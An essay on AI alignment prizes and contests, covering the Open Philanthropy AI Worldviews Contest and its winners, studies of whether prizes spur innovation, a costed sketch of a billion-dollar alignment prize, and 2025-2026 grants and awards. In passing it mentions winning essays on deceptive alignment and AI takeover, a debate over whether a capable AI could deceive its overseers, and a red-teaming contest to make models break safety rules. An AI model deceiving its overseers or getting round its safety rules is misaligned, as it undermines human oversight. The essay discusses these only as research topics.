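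The judges were anonymous Open Philanthropy employees. Their estimates for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10 to about 45 percent, the same two figures at which FTX would have paid $500,000. Their estimates for catastrophe ranged from about 5 to about 50 percent. They worked for the same organisation and had presumably read many of the same reports, yet still disagreed this much, so it would have been surprising if a short essay had changed their minds much.

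The philosopher David Thorstad, who had asked FTX for judges less worried about AI, asked Open Philanthropy for a broader panel. Schukraft shared his concern about groupthink and admitted that the staff might miss an excellent point from someone with a very different worldview. But he replied that the contest was meant to update the staff's thinking, which outsiders would find harder to judge. Thorstad later pointed out that the arguments Open Philanthropy finds compelling may not be the ones that really are, and said that foundations usually put at most one or two of their own people on such a panel. Schukraft was right that staff can better report whether their own minds changed, but this does not answer Thorstad's objection, because staff who wrongly dismiss an argument will also report that it did not move them. FTX's superforecasters partly addressed this problem, but Open Philanthropy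 had no equivalent.

### The winners

Open Philanthropy received 135 entries and awarded the whole purse to six of them (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). That is about $1,670 per entry received, slightly more than in the ELK contest.

| Award | Winner | Work |
|---|---|---|
| First prize, $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | *AGI and the EMH* |
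| First prize, $50,000 | Quintin Pope | *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* |
| Second prize, $37,500 | David Wheaton | *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* |
| Second prize, $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* |
| Third prize, $25,000 | Michael Cohen | *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* |
| Third prize, $25,000 | Alex Bates | *'Dissolving' AI Risk* |
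| Separate award, $75,000 | Forecasting Research Institute | *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* |

Halperin, Mazlish and Chow started from the efficient-market hypothesis (EMH), the idea that prices reflect what investors know. In a textbook model, the real interest rate is *r* = *ρ* + *θg*. Here *g* is expected growth, *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and *ρ* is their impatience, including any chance that they will die before spending their savings. The prospect of AI causing explosive growth would raise *g*, and the prospect of AI likely to kill everyone would raise *ρ*, so either should raise interest rates. With *θ* at 1, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 30 percent a year would add 28 percentage points to the real rate. Actual rates were far lower, so either markets were wrong or such AI was not coming within 30 years.

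Many readers accepted that markets were wrong. Matthew Barnett gave a better answer when he argued that news of transformative AI might not raise interest rates. It could lead people to save and invest more, because they expected longer lives or feared falling far behind the newly rich, and the extra saving would push rates down.

Pope argued against the "sharp left turn", the prediction that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead while the methods that kept it aligned stop working. People who expect this often cite human evolution, since human abilities took off long after human brains evolved. Pope argued that the leap came when people became able to pass large amounts of knowledge from one generation to the next, and that AI developers have no similar untapped gain available. One critic replied that the prediction concerns systems at or above human level, where even a modest gain might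 let an AI deceive its overseers. Pope answered that the essay did address sudden gains at that level and explained why they would be manageable. The critic still objected that an AI that capable could also reflect on the methods used to align it and find flaws in them. If Pope is right about evolution, one argument for a sharp left turn fails, but the turn could still happen for other reasons.

Freitas-Groff estimated the risk from reference classes. He looked at how often comparable events had ended badly before he considered anything specific to AI. The difficulty is choosing what to compare AGI with. Catastrophe looks unlikely if AGI resembles earlier technologies, and much more likely if it resembles the arrival of humans among other animals. Freitas-Groff had acknowledged this problem when he mentioned the project in a comment on the FTX announcement, the day it appeared. His essay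 therefore directly links the two contests, though he said he was "toying with" the project and may have had the idea before the announcement.

Bates's essay drew the most technical criticism. Bates combined many people's estimates for each step towards catastrophe, and readers argued at length over which kind of average he should have used. Jaime Sevilla thought the more serious mistake was to treat the steps as independent. Suppose an optimist gives each of two steps a 10 percent chance and a pessimist gives each 90 percent. Their overall estimates are 1 and 81 percent, which average 41 percent. Treating the steps as independent also pairs each person's answer on one step with the other person's answer on the other, which lowers the average to 25 percent.

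### Whether the essays changed the funder's mind

The essays seem to have changed Open Philanthropy's views very little. A reader asked how it had updated, since the winning essays suggested it should worry less. Schukraft replied that its staff held varied opinions and that, even among the judges, he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". He said the winners were more sceptical of the risk than the staff because the contest had asked for challenges to the staff's views. Another reader asked whether any entry had changed any judge's mind, and got no answer in the discussion.

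Zvi Mowshowitz, who had run the AI Alignment Prize, thought the effort would mostly go to waste. The judges had said they did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, but had not said which ones they found useful, so nobody else knew what to conclude from the results. Mowshowitz had published a rebuttal of the interest-rate essay when it first appeared, and regretted not entering his rebuttal in the contest.

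The choice of winners looks worse with hindsight. An entrant complained that five of the six prizes had gone to essays about risk rather than timing, and the only winning essay about timing argued that AGI was probably far off. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*), whereas Beckstead had given AGI only a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2043.

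A contest that changes few minds can still be useful, because if the best critics try and fail to persuade a funder, the funder has some reason to be more confident in its beliefs. The strength of that reason depends on whether the best critics entered and whether the judges could recognise a good argument. The objections to both contests give reasons to doubt that either was true.

Open Philanthropy thought the best recent challenge to its views came from outside the contest, from the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. In it, forecasters and specialists estimated existential risks and tried to persuade one another. The $75,000 award was purely for recognition, because the tournament had finished in October 2022, before Open Philanthropy announced any contest. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, though it had since recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's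 later research.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, does not appear to have run another essay contest about AI. One of its programme officers is a judge for In Development's *How Will AI Affect Developing Countries?* (2026), a contest that two magazines opened in November 2026 with a top prize of $10,000.

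## Whether prizes work: studies, proposals and practice, 2022 to 2026

Before announcing its essay contest, Open Philanthropy paid the research group Rethink Priorities to study whether prizes work. Rethink Priorities published its review in 2022, focusing on inducement prizes of $100,000 or more, and found surprisingly little good evidence. Most writing about prizes relied on famous cases, and few researchers had tried to estimate what would have happened without the prize. The best studies covered scientific awards, Victorian farm machinery and driverless vehicles, none of which closely resembles an alignment contest.

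### Evidence from other fields

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied 405 recognition prizes that committees had awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They identified 11,539 topics on which a winner had published at least ten papers. They matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that had won no prize but had grown at the same rate over the ten years before the prize, then compared their growth afterward. For example, if a prizewinning topic and its matches each produced 100 papers a year when the prize was awarded, and a decade later the prizewinning topic produced 280 a year while the matches averaged 200, the gap would be 40 percent.

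That was the average gap in papers after ten years. Prizewinning topics also attracted 37 percent more new researchers than the topics they were matched with, and nearly half of the newcomers were at the start of their careers. Extra funding doesn't seem to explain the growth, at least among topics funded by the US National Institutes of Health, where funding stayed flat after the prize.

Jin and colleagues describe the link as non-causal. If prizes did cause growth of this size, they would be a very good tool for field-building. Rethink Priorities thought the design came close to showing causation, which seems a little generous, because a committee may recognise a breakthrough before it shows up in publication counts, and that topic would have grown without the prize. Growth also varied a lot around the average. Only 60 percent of prizewinning topics outgrew their matches, when chance alone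 would give about 50 percent, so a sponsor can't count on any single prize having much effect.

Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, studied the prizes of the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which were announced in advance, as most alignment prizes have been. Each year the society announced which kinds of machine it wanted improved and what it would award. A year later its engineers tested the entries, for example by running harvesting machines on a working farm. Between 1839 and 1939 the society received 15,032 entries and made 1,986 awards. Brunt and colleagues checked whether inventors took out more patents in the categories with prizes.

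The society may have offered prizes where invention was already speeding up, which would make the prizes look more effective than they were. But from 1856 to 1872 it followed a fixed three-year rotation between types of machinery, which is unlikely to have matched natural bursts of invention, so those years provide the best test. During that period, each extra medal was associated with about 8 percent more patents and a gold medal with 12 to 16 percent more, while doubling the cash was associated with less than 1 percent more. The medals had a similar effect on inventors who never entered the competitions, perhaps because everyone in the trade could learn from the list of prizes which problems were worth working on.

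Over the full century, though, Brunt and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on patents. Inventors could also predict the rotation, and some may have delayed a patent until the right year, in which case part of the increase was only a change in timing.

The third study is a 2021 doctoral thesis by Sigurdson, which Rethink Priorities describes in detail. It covers the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles run by a US military research agency. Sigurdson used data on more than 1,600 scientists to compare professors who took part with similar professors who did not. Over the next ten years, participants had 31 percent more coauthors a year, or about four extra people, and the coauthors came from a wider range of disciplines. Few of the new collaborations were with other contestants.

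Professors who join a racing team may be more sociable than those who don't. Sigurdson got broadly similar results after comparing participants only with the non-participants who had looked most likely to enter, and after dropping the top teams, but neither check can rule out this explanation. Building a driverless vehicle also takes several kinds of expertise, whereas one person can write an ELK proposal, so contests for short written proposals probably change how people collaborate much less.

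### Money and prestige

Rethink Priorities concluded that the size of a cash prize is only weakly related to how much innovation follows, and that prestige is usually the stronger incentive. It based this conclusion on six studies that disagreed with one another, but the conclusion matches what Slepnev decided after running the AI Alignment Prize. It also helps explain why entrants often spend far more than they could win. In one private spaceflight contest, 26 teams together spent over $100 million competing for a $10 million prize.

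In the preprint of their paper, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2020) compared different kinds of scientific prize. A topic's citation advantage was 1.9 percent higher when the prize offered money, 5.3 percent higher when it was specific to one discipline, and 14.6 percent higher for each standard deviation in the recency of the winning work. Alignment prizes already tend to reward recent work in a single field, so on this evidence they have the right form.

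AI safety prizes mostly lack the prestige of the prizes in Jin and colleagues' data, which were well enough known to appear on Wikipedia. The AI Alignment Prize had two organisers and lasted 14 months. A sponsor can't easily buy prestige. McKinsey found only a weak correlation between a prize's cash value and how often people mentioned it online. An expert it interviewed said that running a $50,000 prize properly might cost $500,000 or more a year, mostly for publicity and administration.

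The agricultural medals also had a commercial value that an alignment prize lacks. The cash prize covered on average only a third of the price of one winning machine, but a manufacturer could advertise the medal and sell many more machines. An alignment researcher can sell only their own labour, so a prize is worth most to them if employers and funders respect the judges. ARC's contest had this advantage because ARC was hiring.

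Prizes may also attract the wrong entrants. In *Prestige and Profit*, the economic historian Zorina Khan studied several thousand prizes that the Royal Society of Arts offered between 1750 and 1850. Inventors with commercially valuable ideas usually skipped the prizes and took out patents. Researchers don't patent theories of corrigibility, but strong ones can often get a salary or a grant instead of relying on winning a contest. This is less of a worry when the sponsor is looking for people whom employers have overlooked.

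Some of the research on contest design seems to apply to AI alignment prizes. A study of 10,000 software contests found that people try less hard when there are more competitors, but that a larger field still does better overall on very uncertain problems. Alignment is a very uncertain problem, which favours open entry. Other researchers found that giving all the prize money to one winner can produce more novel ideas in a single contest, but discourages the losers from trying hard in the next one. The AI Alignment Prize usually had several winners, but most entrants in its first two rounds still got nothing, which may be part of the reason entries fell.

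Judging is the part of the society's prizes that transfers least well to AI alignment. A common rule in the policy literature is that prizes work best when the goal is clear but the way to reach it is not. The society's engineers could see whether a machine cut the corn, whereas alignment researchers often disagree about whether a proposal is progress.

### What entrants risk

In *Notes on how prizes may fail and how to reduce the risk* (2022), Peter Wildeford, who worked at Rethink Priorities but was writing personally, considered prizes from the entrants' side. He accepted that finished work is easier to judge than plans, that a sponsor need pay only for what it likes, that contests let unknown people show their ability, and that winners get a credential. He also counted it as a benefit that a prize encourages people to do things they would probably have been happy to do anyway, which critics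 of the AI Alignment Prize had treated as its main fault.

But he was sceptical that most prizes would work without a lot of care. Many are too small to justify the effort. Even when the expected winnings are adequate, people are rightly unwilling to gamble with their living costs, and many have no savings to live on while they work. Sponsors often think they have explained what they want when they haven't, and judges may evaluate good work in unexpected ways. The FTX contest soon raised a simpler concern, that the sponsor might be unable to pay.

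His main remedies were to calculate what an average entrant can expect to earn, give promising teams starting money, and offer many small awards for partial success. The starting money would turn part of the prize into a grant, so the sponsor would again have to judge plans. That seems worth accepting to attract people without savings.

In a comment on Wildeford's post, Erich Grunewald estimated how much time contests take, using the example of the Cause Exploration Prizes, in which Open Philanthropy had asked for ideas about new areas to fund. He assumed 143 entries, each taking about 27 hours to research and write and 1.4 hours to judge. That gives about 4,060 hours, or two years of full-time work, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 3.6 years. Entrants spent about 95 percent of that time, so the sponsor saw very little of it. Grunewald did not call the contest a mistake, and he noted that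 some of those hours would not otherwise have gone to useful work.

One reader replied that two years did not seem like much for something so important. Another argued that 143 people bring a range of perspectives that one employee working for two years would not, and expected many of the losing entries to be useful later. Both replies seem right for a contest that collects ideas for new causes, but they are weaker for one like ELK, where many entrants proposed versions of the same idea.

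If entries to alignment contests also took Grunewald's 27 hours, ARC's contest paid entrants an average of about $50 an hour, Open Philanthropy's essay contest about $60 and the AI Alignment Awards about $20. Most entrants earned nothing, and the averages would be much lower for long technical papers.

Besides the money and time involved, having to enter publicly probably discourages some careful people. One of Wildeford's readers was put off by the thought of publishing something poor, and had entered a contest only when most people would not see the entry. Another commenter pointed out that people with less of a reputation to lose may see the possible gain in status as the main reward.

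### A billion-dollar prize

In early autumn 2022, before FTX failed, some people in the field were considering a much larger prize. Karnofsky had expressed tentative interest in funders spending about $1 billion on one. A second team at Rethink Priorities looked into the idea to decide whether to help start an organisation to run it. The author, a self-described junior generalist, spent about 16 hours sketching it out and ended up "mildly excited", but only about a version done especially well.

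The author's comparison was with the Millennium Prizes, which since 2000 have offered $1 million for each of seven famous mathematical problems. The calculation went like this:

1. The prize platform Superlinear had estimated that people had spent 1 million hours on one of the seven, the P versus NP problem. If the others received as much attention, the total is 7 million hours over about 20 years, or 350,000 a year.
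2. A reasonably successful alignment prize might attract half a year's worth of that attention, or 175,000 hours.
3. If the prize costs $1 billion, each hour costs about $5,700. If $100 million would attract the same people, each hour costs about $570.

The author also considered a much better outcome, with a 5 percent chance, in which the prize attracts a quarter of the Millennium total.

| Outcome | Research hours | Cost per hour, $1 billion | Cost per hour, $100 million | Same, if the smaller prize attracts 80% of the hours |
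|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 175,000 | $5,700 | $570 | $710 |
| Best 5% | 1.75 million | $570 | $57 | $71 |

The author estimated that all work ever done on AI safety came to about 3.1 million hours. The median outcome would add about 5 percent to that total, and the better outcome about 50 percent.

At $570 an hour, a year of full-time work costs $1.14 million, and at $5,700 it costs $11.4 million. Either would be an extremely high salary, and the author acknowledged that offering very large salaries might be better, because a salary buys someone's full attention. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the prize, because it assumes that the sponsor pays out in full. If nobody solves the problem, the sponsor keeps most of the money and the hours cost it almost nothing. If someone does solve a problem worth a billion dollars, the cost per hour hardly matters. The calculation leaves out the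 most important factor, which is how likely a solution is.

The Millennium comparison is also shaky. The first step assumes that the other six problems attracted as much work as P versus NP. The author noted that the prizes have had two decades to attract attention and target one well-defined profession. A reviewer, Oliver Zhang, pointed out that they also have great prestige among mathematicians, which an alignment prize would not start with. The author accepted that this weakened the case somewhat, and thought in retrospect that existing alignment and machine learning contests would have been a better baseline. On the rough figures above, those contests paid well under $100 per hour of work.

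A colleague doubted that the money would attract the right people. The prize would be worthwhile only if it drew mostly people who were not already working on alignment, but established computer scientists earn good salaries and lose a lot by changing subject. One alternative was to run several $10 million contests, each aimed at a different group, such as mathematicians or philosophers.

The main obstacle was that nobody had a suitable question. The question would have to matter for the hardest parts of alignment, be one that outsiders could work on, and have an answer that people could check. An outsider is unlikely to spend years on a problem if winning depends on whether five alignment researchers like the solution. The Future Fund had suggested more concrete targets, such as completely reverse-engineering a neural network of a certain size, or making an image classifier almost impossible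 to fool without lowering its average performance. These are easier to check, but someone could achieve either without showing how to align a far more capable system. By one cited estimate, between zero and five people were seriously comparing research agendas to find out which problems mattered most.

The author therefore recommended finding the question first, by bringing alignment researchers together and surveying the people the prize was meant to attract. A poor question could waste a great deal of talent and make the field look frivolous. Such a prize might also lead people to find ways to make AI more capable instead of safer.

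The money was gone by the time the sketch appeared. The author added a warning that funding had changed significantly and that the remark about Karnofsky's interest was now "much more questionable". FTX's collapse removed the funder most eager to test large prizes, and no other funder seems to have offered anything close to $100 million for an alignment problem since. A sponsor with the money would also have needed a suitable question to set.

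### Grants and prizes in 2025 and 2026

Larger sums have since gone into grants. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new partners raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The total is more than forty times what the AI Alignment Prize, ARC's contest, the AI Alignment Awards and Open Philanthropy's essay contest paid out combined.

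The first round attracted over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60. The recipients include Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study how rules and information shape people's behaviour and will apply their methods to AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will test a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

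Critics of the AI Alignment Awards had expected contests to put off established outsiders like these. A professor with a research group needs money for staff and computing before the work starts, and a small chance of $16,000 afterwards doesn't help much. An unknown person with one good idea may find it easier to write it up than to convince a funder that they can carry out a project. The institute assessed each team's capability, whereas ARC needed to read only the proposal.

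Grants also waste applicants' time. More than 90 percent of applications to the Alignment Project failed, compared with about 72 percent of proposals in ARC's contest. Unlike a rejected application, which is only a plan, a losing contest entry leaves behind finished work if its author publishes it.

Grants also have the problem of additionality, since a funder may support work that someone else would have paid for. The Gates Foundation tried to measure something similar in Grand Challenges, a programme that sets problems in global health and funds proposals to solve them. It rejected about 97 percent of the ideas it received and surveyed the people who had submitted the rejected ones. Rethink Priorities reports that 43 percent of respondents said they had come up with their idea in response to the challenge, and 8 percent said they had found other funding for it. These answers are self-reported,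 and it is unclear whether the winning ideas were equally new. The survey resembles one that a commenter had proposed for applicants when the AI Alignment Prize closed.

Sponsors still offer prizes. In October 2026 the security company Gray Swan relaunched its contest for finding ways to make leading AI models break their safety rules, with $300,000 in prize money (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Judges can test an attack by running it, which makes entries easier to judge than work on alignment theory.

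Max Harms has gone back to rewarding theory, but by paying for existing work rather than running a contest. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) announced $48,000 in awards from the Corrigibility Research Fund in September 2026, after giving out $27,000 in July. The $75,000 went to about two dozen researchers, including $14,000 to Rubi Hudson for a method of constructing goals that allow later changes. Harms thought Hudson's work was perhaps the clearest advance of the past year, though he considered none of the year's publications a huge leap.

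Because these are recognition prizes, nobody had to spend weeks on an entry that might lose. Harms deliberately passed over some of the best-known thinkers, including Christiano and Soares, in favour of active researchers who had not yet "made it". The awards reflect one person's judgement, a drawback Harms acknowledged when he asked readers how to improve the process.

Harms planned to award more than $60,000 in December 2026 and hoped that in future years the prizes would become "regular, predictable, and large" enough for researchers to aim for them. Defenders of the AI Alignment Prize had similar hopes for that prize.
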